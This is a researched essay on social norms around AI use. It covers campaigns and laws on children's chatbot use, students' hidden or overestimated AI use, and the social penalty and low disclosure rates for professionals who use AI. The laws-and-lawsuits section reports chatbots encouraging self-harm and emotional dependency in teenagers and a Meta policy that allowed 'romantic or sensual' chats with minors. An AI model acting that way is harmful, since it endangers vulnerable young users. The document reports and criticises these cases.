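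Fairplay argues for the pause partly by pointing to teenagers who killed themselves after using chatbots. The deaths that led to the best-known lawsuits followed long private conversations with companions or general chatbots, so they are weak evidence about a maths tutor in a classroom. A stronger argument for the pause is that nobody has shown the classroom products work. The Parabola Center's *Student-First AI Policy*, a model policy for school districts, argues that companies often fail to support their claims with independent data. It also cites an internal Google presentation about winning children's loyalty early.

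Mothers Against Media Addiction (MAMA), which the journalist Julie Scelfo launched in 2024, modeled its name and its network of local chapters on MADD's. It advises parents and campaigns for phone-free schools and for legal safeguards on the products children use. Campaigners on chatbots have also adopted MADD's most effective tactic, testimony from parents. In September 2025, Garcia and other parents told a US Senate subcommittee what had happened to their children. These parents direct their anger at companies, as the "truth" campaign did with tobacco firms, rather than at users, as MADD did with drivers. This avoids blaming the teenagers who use chatbots, but it gives other families a less clear rule to follow.

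Common Sense Media has the clearest rule for families. Its *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026) says AI companionship is not safe for anyone under 18. The organisation also lobbies for laws and urges parents to talk to their children about AI. In the March survey, 56% of children said a parent had discussed using it safely.

There seems to be no parents' pledge on AI close to the size of the Parent Pact. The nearest equivalent is in Chicago, where a parents' group asks school board candidates to pledge support for a three-year pause on generative AI and limits on screen time. By early September 2026, 24 of 46 candidates had signed, according to Illinois Families for Public Schools' *NY & LA limit screentime, genAI in schools* (2026). The pledge commits politicians, who can be held to it in public, but does not commit parents to anything at home.

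No published study seems to have measured whether any of these campaigns changed how children use AI. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey every year, which will show trends but not their causes. Its publicity may work against its advice. "Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions" tells teenagers that most of their peers have used them, which is the kind of message Cialdini and colleagues warned about in their Petrified Forest study. The organisation could truthfully say instead that 88% of children would take their feelings to an adult or a friend first.

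### The school moratoriums

The clearest results so far are changes in school rules. In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted pupils' use of generative AI. New York City's restriction lasts one year and covers pupils up to the eighth grade (about age 14). It affects nearly 600,000 pupils, about two thirds of the total, according to Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*. Los Angeles's restriction covers every grade. The Parabola Center credits local advocacy for both decisions, but this is the campaigners' own account. New York's campaigners had wanted two years, and they worry about exemptions for high school pilots and some widely used products.

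The Los Angeles school district blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York's did so a month later, but by August 2023 New York had embraced it and Los Angeles was considering looser rules (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Those bans were a quick reaction to a new product, whereas the current moratoriums follow organised campaigns and several years of experience. They may therefore last longer, although New York's will expire unless officials renew it.

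A school rule also covers only part of children's AI use, because pupils who can't use a chatbot in class can still use one for homework that evening. In the March survey, 44% of the children who used AI did so on a school device and 78% on their own device.

### Laws, lawsuits and company limits

New York State's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's followed in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are talking to a machine. California's law adds protections for users the company knows are minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break and measures against sexually explicit material. It also lets people who are harmed sue. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. Australian industry codes,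 in effect since March 2026, require companion services to protect children from sexual and self-harm content.

Many more proposals are pending. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August. In April, Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act. The Senate Commerce Committee's summary, *CHATBOT Act* (2026), cites reports that chatbots have encouraged self-harm and emotional dependency and warns that the risks grow with long conversations. The bill would make companies require a parent-controlled family account for any user they know is under 13. For teenagers, companies would have to notify a parent and obtain consent, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*. Parents could set time limits and switch off rewards and notifications.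 The bill had left committee by August, according to ITIF (2026), but it had not become law.

A second Senate proposal, the GUARD Act, would make companies check users' ages. Its first version covered nearly every chatbot, but its sponsors later narrowed it to AI companions. eWeek reports that a committee voted 22 to 0 for a bill restricting children's chatbots, almost certainly the GUARD Act.

Lawsuits and publicity have pushed some companies to act faster than legislation has. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations in November 2025. Two months later, the company and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, so no court decided whether a chatbot had caused a death. In August 2025, Reuters uncovered an internal Meta policy that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors. Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms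 to Children* describes the response, which included a Senate investigation and a warning letter to technology companies from 44 state attorneys general.

Most companies' age limits do little by themselves. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot exclude children under 13, and Anthropic excludes everyone under 18 from Claude, but 58% of American 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot by March. Like Japan's early seat belt law, the limits carry no penalty for people who ignore them.

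### Objections and replies

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, objects to the CHATBOT Act in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026). Mullin points out that families disagree about how much independence a teenager should have, while the bill would make companies offer every parent a full record of a teenager's conversations. Mullin contrasts this with a library, where a 17-year-old can borrow a book without asking her parents. The records would also attract hackers and lawyers. Companies that risk liability for misjudging a user's age would probably ask all users for identification or a face scan.

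EFF raises similar objections to the narrower GUARD Act, under which even parents who want their teenager to use a companion would face obstacles. Some researchers also have doubts about age checks. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, raises concerns about privacy and about users finding ways round the rules.

Ambrose, who writes for ITIF, sees a repeat of the panic over social media. Ambrose argues that legislators are copying bans and age checks that failed there, and that children will lose useful tools as a result. But Ambrose accepts that recent suicides show a need for rules on how chatbots handle suicidal conversations. Ambrose recommends a setting that parents would turn on once per device to tell every app that the user is a child, and praises the CHATBOT Act for letting parents adjust their children's chatbots, the provision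 EFF likes least.

The charge of panic is partly fair for claims about loneliness, because nearly all of that evidence is correlational. It hardly applies to criticism of Meta's policy, which was a written company rule and needed no statistics to interpret. Campaigners can also answer that much of what they propose would not restrict useful tools. Common Sense Media's advice against companions does not rule out a chatbot that sets practice questions, and Fairplay's model law would not ban chatbots. Fairplay's five-year school pause is more open to the objection, because it would remove helpful products along with harmful ones until schools had tested them.

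Supporters of legislation also reply that parents acting alone have already failed. *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* (2026), from the conservative America First Policy Institute, describes a Texas family who had banned social media and blocked every app rated above 12. Apple's store rated Character.AI as suitable from 12, so the block didn't stop their autistic son from downloading it at 15 without their knowledge. His mother sued in December 2024. The family had done what ITIF recommends, but the app's rating was wrong. The case is a good argument for accurate ratings, but a weaker one for letting parents read every conversation.

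### Whether a parents' pledge could work

The Parent Pact is about phones, which parents buy on a particular day and other families can see. Phones also create a coordination problem, because a child without one misses the group chat. Many uses of AI involve neither a distinct, visible purchase nor a coordination problem.

In a class of 30 children aged about 11 that matched the March survey's averages for ages 9 to 12, about 24 would use AI and 17 would have used a chatbot. The table estimates how many would have used it for each purpose. The last two columns are judgements, not survey results.

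| Use | Children | Can parents see it? | Does a child lose by stopping alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summaries in search results | 20 | Rarely | She can hardly avoid them |
| Fun or entertainment | 22 | Often | Not much |
| Schoolwork | 18 | At the kitchen table, but not on a school laptop | Yes, if it raises classmates' marks |
| Advice about health or body | 10 | Rarely | She may lose useful information |
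| Practising conversations | 9 | Rarely | She may lose useful practice |
| Feelings or personal problems | 7 | Rarely | Not much, if she has someone to talk to |
| AI toys | Unknown | Yes | Perhaps, if friends have them |

Parents could coordinate most easily on AI toys. Other parents and children will see a talking bear in a child's bedroom, and the bear is often a birthday present from another family, so refusing it is easier if the whole class knows about the family's decision. Companion apps would be the next easiest because parents can see them in a phone's list of apps, although the Texas case shows that they have to look. A pledge that said "no AI toys and no companion apps before 16" would be about as clear as the Parent Pact.

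Parents benefit less from refusing AI companions together than from refusing phones together. A child without a companion isn't left out of a group chat, so a parent can say no whatever other families do. Parents might still learn from a pledge that others also object to companions, which is an injunctive norm, and it might prompt some who had never thought about it to check whether their children use them.

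Schoolwork comes closest to a coordination problem. Several of the 18 pupils may prefer that everyone wrote their own essays, but anyone who stops using AI alone risks a lower mark than a classmate who didn't. Parents can't solve this by signing a pledge, because they can't see what other children do at home, and a parent who suspects cheating has good reason to break it. A teacher can solve it by having pupils write in class, where she can watch them and AI use at home doesn't help them. Some of the 18 also use AI well, for instance to have an idea explained a second time, and a pledge against "AI for homework" would rule that out too.

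A campaign would most want to reach the seven children who discuss their feelings with AI, but they are also the hardest for it to help. In the March survey, AI users who felt lonely were more likely to have done this (45%) than those who rarely or never felt lonely (31%). Few parents sign pledges, as the Parent Pact shows, and those who do probably already know how their children are feeling.

Disapproval could also make matters worse for these seven. KRDO's *Young people turn to AI to be 'their real, unfiltered selves'* describes how teenagers hide from one another for fear of being filmed and mocked, and how some turn to AI because it seems safer. If parents have publicly promised that nobody in the class does this, a child who does has one more thing to hide. Of the 17 chatbot users, about three will have seen something they felt was wrong, and at the national rate only one of those three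 told an adult. If the pledge made that child afraid to speak up, it would do harm, as stigma did when it led smokers to hide their habit from doctors.

Parents could enforce such a pledge by monitoring their children's conversations, which is roughly what the CHATBOT Act would make possible. Many families would accept that for a 9-year-old, but EFF's objection is strong for a 16-year-old, because surveillance harms teenagers most in their private uses of chatbots.

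A pledge about where children use chatbots may be more practical than one about what they use them for. Parents of 11-year-olds could agree that chatbots stay on a shared computer in a shared room, and that a child who reports something upsetting will not lose access. This would leave useful purposes alone and let parents see at least some of the other uses. The pledge has to start early, because 64% of AI users aged 9 to 12 already use it on a device of their own, as do 83% of those aged 13 to 15.

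The Parent Pact may therefore do more to limit children's chatbot use than a new pledge specifically about chatbots. A child without a smartphone has fewer places to talk to a companion in private, and her parents don't need to keep up with which apps exist. Signing the pact would not affect AI use on school laptops, which only the school can control. Among the younger AI users, 47% have used AI on a school laptop.

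## University students' use of AI and their beliefs about other students

Many American colleges have told students that their classmates drink less than they think, and The Hechinger Report suggests that those campaigns may hold lessons for AI. But survey results conflict on whether students overestimate how much others use AI, and the figures are harder to believe than those on drinking.

### What students say about themselves and about others

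Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago for *Underreporting of AI use*. About 60% said they used AI tools such as ChatGPT, but 90% said the average student did. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), a podcast interview, Imas said that the median student thought others used AI four to five days a week, while the most common answer about their own use was zero to one day.

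In *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) asked students about particular uses of AI. The table gives their results for 1,003 students across the United States, as reported by Whitford (2026) in *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*.

| Use of AI | Students who said they did it | Students who said their peers did |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining difficult concepts | 61% | 58% |
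| Making outlines | 35% | 50% |
| Summarising assigned readings | 39% | 60% |
| Drafting essays | 23% | 54% |
| Getting problem-set answers without trying to understand them | 11% | 49% |
| Pasting in AI text with little editing | 8% | 50% |

The gap is wider for uses that are harder to defend. Among the researchers' own students, it was even larger for essays, at 17% against 63% (Dartmouth, 2026).

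At Middlebury, a small liberal arts college in Vermont, students' estimates of their peers' AI use nearly matched the use students reported. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed Middlebury students between December 2024 and February 2025. On average, 474 students guessed that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, and 62.0% of those 474 said they used AI at least a few times a month. The two questions do not match exactly, because "regularly" could mean every week and the second question included use outside schoolwork.

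Some students underestimate how many of their peers use AI. In *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025), a study of American computing students, 75% said they used AI for homework at least occasionally, but only half thought that 75% or more of their peers did.

### Hidden use or mistaken beliefs

The Chicago researchers think students report less AI use for themselves than for their peers mainly because they hide their own use. Their method, indirect questioning, relies on people being more willing to admit something about their friends than about themselves. Since the students surveyed are also one another's peers, the two answers should roughly agree if everyone were honest and well informed.

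That reasoning works for a question about what share of students use AI, but The Hechinger Report describes a question about the average student. If exactly 60% of students used AI and everyone knew it, all of them could truthfully say that the average student did. The survey would then show 60% of students using AI and 100% saying the average student does, even though nobody had lied or made a mistake. The answers about days per week avoid this problem and still show a wide gap.

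The researchers then asked 98 undergraduates to explain the gap. Most pointed to shame. Some said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or "not able to complete coursework independently", and one mentioned the fear of expulsion. Another thought that a small group of heavy users made everyone else believe that all students used AI. We can't tell from these explanations whether students underreport their own use or overestimate other students' use, because a student who wrongly believed that everybody used AI would also conclude that those who denied it were lying. Imas estimates that about 90% of students use AI, partly because he sees ChatGPT open on laptops in his classes, but he accepts that nobody has checked what students do on their computers.

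A list experiment can measure hidden behaviour without asking about friends. Half the students see four harmless statements and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four and a fifth, "I have used AI to cheat." If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.2, about 20% have used AI to cheat, although no individual has admitted it. Nguyen and Goto used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* and found almost three times as much cheating with AI as students admitted when asked directly.

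Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues also used an indirect method in a much larger survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities. In an interview with Kapoor for the university, Chirikov said that at least 9% of the students who used AI had cheated with it. Contractor and Reyes cite another study designed to reduce dishonest answers, which estimated that 16% of students had used AI in an exam or assignment without saying so.

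Both estimates are much closer to the share of American students who admit to the worst uses than to the half who say their peers do these things. Students probably hide some misuse and exaggerate how common it is among their peers. But Chirikov's data come from spring 2024, when the tools were weaker and fewer students used them, and students who broke a rule without realising it would not be counted. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) also warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that indirect methods sometimes confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive.

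Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon mention a third possibility, that students describe the worst behaviour they have seen among many peers. They doubt this explains everything, because the two columns match well for uses such as explaining concepts. But nobody would single out those uses as bad behaviour, so the match is only weak evidence against this explanation.

### What publishing the true figure would do

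Suppose a university publishes a figure for AI use and students believe it. Suppose also that every 10-point correction to their beliefs about others moves their own use by 1 point in the same direction:

change in use = 0.1 × (published figure − believed figure)

The 0.1 is invented and may be too high, since a campaign at Antwerp corrected students' beliefs but they drank as much as before. The table treats Chicago's 90% as a guess about the share of students who use AI. The 70% for computing students is a rough average calculated from the ranges they chose.

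| Figure published | Published | Believed | Change in use (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, if students were honest | 60% | 90% | −3.0 |
| Chicago, if the true figure is 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Middlebury, at least a few times a month | 62.0% | 64.5% | −0.3 |
| Middlebury, at least a few times a week | 36.9% | 64.5% | −2.8 |
| Middlebury, any use that semester | 82.7% | 64.5% | +1.8 |
| Computing students, homework at least on occasion | 75.4% | about 70% | +0.5 |

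All three Middlebury figures come from the same survey. In a college of about 2,800 students, publicizing one would lead to 7 fewer users, another to 77 fewer and the third to about 50 more. The college could publicize only the figure that suits its aims, but students might notice. The student newspaper's survey in spring 2025 found that 85% of respondents used AI in their classes.

An accurate message would show about half of the computing students that AI use is more common than they had thought, which can cause a boomerang effect. At Chicago, if Imas is right, a poster saying that only 60% of students use AI would be false, and students who see ChatGPT on the laptops around them would not believe it.

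AI use also changes faster than drinking. At Middlebury, adoption rose from 9% before spring 2023 to 83% by autumn 2024, so a printed figure could be out of date within a term. Seeing the figure rise may encourage more people to use AI.

Most universities do not want to reduce every kind of AI use, since asking a chatbot to explain a concept may help a student learn. A campaign would do better to publish figures for particular uses, such as the 23% who draft essays with AI. Dartmouth recommends something close to this, together with clear guidance, to ease the pressure students feel to keep up. But students have the most reason to lie about the uses with the widest gaps, which would make the most striking posters.

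### Shame and unclear rules

A university can publish what students approve of (an injunctive norm) instead of what they do, so that it doesn't have to rely on students admitting their own AI use. In St. Olaf College's *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026), 89% agreed that using AI to complete tests or assignments is academic dishonesty. The college could truthfully publish that figure, but it would tell students something new only if they underestimate how many of their classmates agree, which the survey does not seem to have measured.

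Disapproval can also lead students to hide their AI use. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone’s using it, but no one is allowed to talk about it*, interviewed 23 students at a large American public university and found what they call "AI shame" across the campus. Students often broke the official rules, which they found generic and inconsistent, and followed the habits of their friends and classmates. The students thought blanket bans would make people hide their use even more. Everyone who volunteered had already used AI, and the sample is too small to establish how common these experiences are.

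In the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*, Kale says students feel they need AI to keep up, while professors and classmates imply that using it is bad. A campaign that made AI in general look shameful would probably worsen this conflict and make students less willing to ask a teacher whether a particular use is allowed.

*Knowing the Rules Is Not Enough* (Bischof, Schön and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 151 students in computing-related programmes at a university in Hannover, Germany, in late 2024. More than half were unsure whether their own use of AI complied with the rules their department had introduced that year. Knowing the rules was only weakly to moderately linked to students' behaviour. The study covers one department and relies on self-reports.

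Confusion is less common elsewhere. At Middlebury, where each department or teacher sets the rules, 19% of students found them unclear, although only 31% knew how to cite AI properly. At St. Olaf, 92% felt confident that they knew when using AI was ethical. But students can be confident and still disagree with one another or with their teachers, so a poster about what most students consider acceptable cannot replace a rule on, for example, whether they may use AI to correct an essay's grammar.

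### Using AI because others do

Some students use AI because they think they will fall behind otherwise. In the national survey, 39% felt they had to use it because their peers did, and 70% said AI had made take-home work unfair. Only 14% of incoming Dartmouth students felt this pressure, compared with 40% of current students. The incoming students were looking back on high school, so the difference may reflect the kind of work colleges assign as much as the habits of other students.

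Chirikov connects cheating to competition for grades, which students need for internships and graduate school. One student told Fu and colleagues, "I feel like I almost have to use AI to succeed". Some Middlebury students objected to AI bans, arguing that students who obey them are at a disadvantage to classmates who use AI secretly.

This kind of pressure can exist even when people doubt that a technology is good for them. Bursztyn, Imas and Jiménez-Durán (2025) ran experiments with parents making decisions about AI in education. Learning that unstructured use could be harmful lowered parents' opinion of AI and made them more inclined to ban it in schools, but did not reduce their own demand for it. Information about other people's use barely changed parents' view of AI's quality, so the researchers attribute adoption to social pressure rather than to parents learning from others that AI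 works. Like the TikTok users who would have paid for everybody to leave, the parents wanted a product they had doubts about.

A norm message can relieve the pressure to use AI if that pressure comes from a mistaken belief about other students. A student who uses AI for essays only because she thinks half her classmates do might stop if she learned that a quarter do. If the belief is accurate, the university has to change the assessment instead, as Imas has done in his own course. Almost all of its assignments were once take-home, and he now tests the basic material in class. Chirikov warns that timed exams cover only a narrow set of skills, so moving all assessment into the exam hall would leave other skills untested.

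Rules may change behaviour more than messages would. At Middlebury, 52.5% of students said they would probably use AI in a class that allowed it freely, and 13.3% in a class that banned it. Each student rated every policy in one question, which may have exaggerated the contrast. In a Norwegian study that gave each person a single policy, a ban lowered intended use by 21 points among men and 37 among women. Both studies measured only intended use. If women obeyed a ban more than men did, it would put women at a disadvantage.

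### A trial of encouragement and guidance in Chile

A randomised trial with real exams suggests that universities should worry less about how many students use AI and more about how they use it. For *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) built an assistant from ten semesters of teaching materials for an econometrics course at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile. Every student could open it in the free version of ChatGPT.

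Before the midterm exam, Gallegos randomly chose a third of the students to receive three messages encouraging them to try the assistant. The analysis included 303 students. Among those who got no messages, 51% said they had used the assistant, and the messages raised that share by 11 percentage points. Midterm results rose by 0.05 standard deviations, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

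Before the final exam, Gallegos drew new groups and sent about half of the students three emails on how to study with the assistant. The emails suggested asking it to tutor them step by step and set practice questions, and told them to check its answers. This time results rose by 0.21 standard deviations, which would move an average student ahead of about 58% of those who got no emails. The share who passed rose almost 13 points from 65%. For the business students, whose written and multiple-choice answers were scored separately, the gain came from questions that required written reasoning, and multiple-choice scores did not change.

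About a third of the students who were not sent the emails saw the advice anyway, many through friends, so its effect on those who read it was probably larger than 0.21. Nearly all students (95%) already used an AI tool to study, which left little room for a campaign about whether to use AI at all.

The difference between the two results is uncertain, because the margin of error for the encouragement runs from about −0.17 to +0.28, which includes the 0.21 from the guidance. The final also mattered more than the midterm, so students may have taken the second set of messages more seriously. Other research partly supports the guidance result. Contractor and Reyes cite three experiments that steered learners towards using AI as a helper rather than letting it do the work. This improved learners' later scores without AI in two of the experiments, but not in the third.

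Neither set of messages in Chile mentioned what other students did, so the trial did not test a norm campaign. A registered Australian trial, *Gaps in Generative AI Adoption* (Incekara-Hafalir and Li, 2025), comes closer to testing one. The researchers planned to ask 200 students how many of their peers used AI and approved of it, with bonuses for the most accurate guesses. But the second stage, with 300 students, was designed to correct beliefs about employers. Half the students would learn how much employers value AI skills, and the rest would get no information. The registry entry, last updated in November 2025, gives no results.

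The Australian researchers wanted to know why women use AI less than men, and so whether mistaken beliefs hold some students back. Chirikov has a similar worry about low-income students. A poster saying that fewer students use AI than people think would reach these students too, and might discourage those who already use it least. No published trial seems to have tested whether such a message changes AI use. Such a trial would need a better measure than students' own reports, such as the difference between their marks on take-home work and in supervised exams.

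## Using and disclosing AI in professional work

Students often hide their use of AI because admitting it feels like admitting laziness. Professionals have the same worry, even though many of the bodies that set their standards permit AI. These bodies promote the norm that professionals may use AI if they check the result and say that they used it.

Scientific publishers were the first to adopt disclosure. Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, several publishers and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, agreed that an AI system cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. They asked authors to disclose any help they had from AI. *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), an account of a panel of journal editors, shows how demanding disclosure can be. Under one set of rules, authors must name the tool, its version and developer,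 the date, the purpose and the passages affected. One audience member had consulted many models in about a hundred exchanges and could no longer remember them all.

Disclosing AI use takes only a minute, but unlike the slower work of checking AI output, it may make colleagues respect a person less. Since 2025, researchers have run a series of experiments to measure how much respect people lose.

### How people judge those who use AI

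*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. In one, 497 participants imagined using either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to mention the tool. In another, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than both other groups.

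The other two experiments show when the penalty shrinks. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes 1,718 people acting as hiring managers, whose pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while frequent users tended to choose daily users. When the job clearly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails, the penalty disappeared. All the participants judged strangers from a short description, so a colleague with a reputation for hard work might be penalised less.

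People judge AI use harshly in personal tasks, where it suggests the user does not care, and much more mildly in technical ones such as writing code, according to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*. Yet when Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed reviewers identical code in *The hidden penalty of using AI at work*, those who believed an engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

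*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In every one, participants had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that, in these experiments, trust fell by 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, and by 20% when clients learned that a graphic designer had used it. Trust also fell when the person said that AI had only proofread the text, or that a human had reviewed the output. This is a serious problem for the professional norm, which asks people to say almost exactly that. Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the use.

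Silence seems to cost much less. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 Americans an email and asked what they thought of the sender. Some participants learned that the sender had written it, some that AI had, some that it could be either, and some learned nothing about its origin. A reader who doesn't know the origin should weigh up both possibilities:

impression = (chance of a human writer × impression of a human writer) + (chance of AI × impression of an AI user)

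Suppose readers give 80 points to a sender who wrote her own email and 50 to one who used AI. If there is a 46% chance that she used AI, a sender should get about 66 when readers don't know how she wrote the email. The point scores are invented, but 46% is the share of participants who had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. In the experiment, readers who were told nothing about the email's origin judged the sender about as favourably as if she had written the whole email herself. Those who were told she might have used AI still judged her too favourably.

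Most of these participants judged imaginary people. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 American freelancers for a real job sorting images with the help of AI recommendations. About 30% would get a second job at double pay, depending partly on ratings from a human resources specialist. The specialist saw every worker's accuracy and, for a randomly chosen group, also saw how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

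Workers whose reliance on AI was visible switched to its answer 26.2% of the time, compared with 30.5% for other workers, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. This modest loss occurred even though the workers knew that the specialist's only task was to predict who would be most accurate at the same AI-assisted job. Assuring them that the specialist knew about their good record made no difference. When Almog had returning workers rate one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their pay depended on picking accurate partners.

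Some people will even pay to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), one group earned a £1 bonus for counting emojis in a grid, some of them with an AI's help. A second group of 491 people could then spend their own money to destroy part of that bonus, at a cost of one penny for every five pence destroyed. On average, they each spent about 7 pence to destroy 36% of the bonus of someone who had used AI for every task. People who said they had not used AI lost more than people whose non-use the researchers had recorded, so even an honest denial did not fully protect them. The task differs from most professional work because AI can replace all the effort of counting emojis.

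### What a norm could change

Schroeder and Prentice's work at Princeton addressed a mistaken belief about drinking, but a similar campaign about AI at work would have little to correct. Reif and colleagues' participants correctly expected a penalty for using AI, and workers in Almog's study judged others as harshly as they feared others would judge them. Publishing what colleagues think of AI users might confirm those fears.

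Telling people how many of their colleagues use AI may work better. In Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), 130 people imagined an acquaintance in human resources who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns, and when asked about common practice, many said that people did not normally do the job this way. In a follow-up experiment, disclosure made a person's way of working seem less typical, and then less committed and authentic. If unfamiliarity is a large part of the problem, the loss of trust should fade as AI becomes ordinary, but the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* describes this as still unclear.

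Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, directly tested the effect of a descriptive norm. They asked 245 participants to imagine being a new consultant who has to write a market analysis and can ask either an AI tool or a senior analyst for help. The newcomer sees which one others at the firm usually ask, makes a choice fixed by the researchers, and then hears that the client is disappointed. Participants rated their regret from 1 to 5. The averages below combine the versions in which the newcomer watched colleagues and those in which she watched her manager, which did not differ significantly.

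| What others at the firm do | Regret after asking AI | Regret after asking the analyst | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the analyst | 4.32 | 3.19 | 1.13 |
| Ask AI | 3.90 | 3.25 | 0.65 |

The norm reduced the extra regret from choosing AI by a little under half. Even so, a newcomer who followed the local habit of using AI felt more regret than one who ignored it and asked the analyst, possibly in part because people found it easier to blame a human adviser than a machine. The experiment covered only projects that went badly, and it relied on imagined disappointment, which is a weak substitute for real disappointment.

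A simple comparison shows why many people keep quiet in the meantime. Let D be the reputation a professional loses by disclosing, E the larger amount she loses if somebody exposes her, and q the chance of exposure. Leaving her conscience aside, silence pays when

q × E < D

If disclosing AI use lowers trust in a professional by 20 points and being exposed lowers it by 30, staying silent preserves more trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two thirds. The 30 is an invented figure, since the Arizona experiments establish only that exposure lowers trust more than disclosure does. Both losses and the chance of exposure differ a great deal between academic publishing, mathematics and law.

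### Academic publishing

Journals quickly wrote rules on AI, but most authors seem to have ignored them. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70% had a policy on AI by January 2025. Of those with a policy, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI and 2 allowed it without disclosure. He and Bu then used statistical patterns in wording to estimate how much of the text in 5.2 million abstracts came from AI. The share rose at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

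They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 (0.1%) disclosed AI help with the writing. The disclosure rate rose to 0.43% in early 2025, when the estimated share of AI text was about 40 times as high. This ratio is only a rough guide because it compares a share of text with a share of papers. If many authors used AI for just a few paragraphs, the true gap is wider.

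He and Bu suggest that policies may still be guiding some authors towards disclosure, but their data offer little support for this. Two thirds of the papers with a disclosure appeared in journals with a policy, about the share expected by chance, since 70% of journals have one. They did not know when each journal had introduced its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to have an effect. They also looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgments sections, while some journals collect them through the submission system.

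Newer counts are higher and vary widely. In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) studied 256 engineering journals and found that 31 words AI models tend to overuse, such as "delve" and "intricate", appeared far more often in 2025 abstracts than earlier trends predicted, while similarly formal control words became rarer. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) looked at the computer science conferences EMNLP and ICLR.

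| Papers | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|
| Leading journals, 2023 to early 2025 (He and Bu) | 0.1% |
| Engineering journals, 2025 (Cokyasar) | 3.7% |
| Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | 40% |
| Papers submitted to ICLR 2026 (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | 64% |

Computer scientists are probably less embarrassed about using AI than other researchers, but how a venue asks about AI use also seems to affect disclosure. ICLR encouraged a separate section on AI use, and EMNLP let authors answer in a submission checklist. In engineering, four in five disclosures came from a single publisher, which suggests that something in its procedures prompted them.

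Even where disclosure rates are high, the disclosures may tell readers little. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists, who thought disclosure most necessary when AI had generated data or proposed hypotheses, and rarely necessary when it had polished the prose. Yet 96.5% of the ICLR statements mentioned editing text and only 2.1% mentioned generating data. Polishing may be more common, but it is also the easiest use to admit. Although 71% of the researchers expected authors to take responsibility for the result, only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP statements did so. One statement appeared word for word in 95 unrelated ICLR submissions, and a detection program classified it as AI-written.

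Researchers give several reasons for not disclosing AI use. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) emphasises shame, and He and Bu add that many authors do not know the rules or cannot tell how much help they must report. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers in which some did not disclose because they considered AI use normal. So normalising AI use may not be enough to normalise disclosure.

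Disclosure may also harm some researchers more than others. An author who admits to using AI for translation reveals that English is not her first language, and Mohapatra and Pruthi worry that reviewers may hold this against her. They suggest hiding AI disclosures until the review is over.

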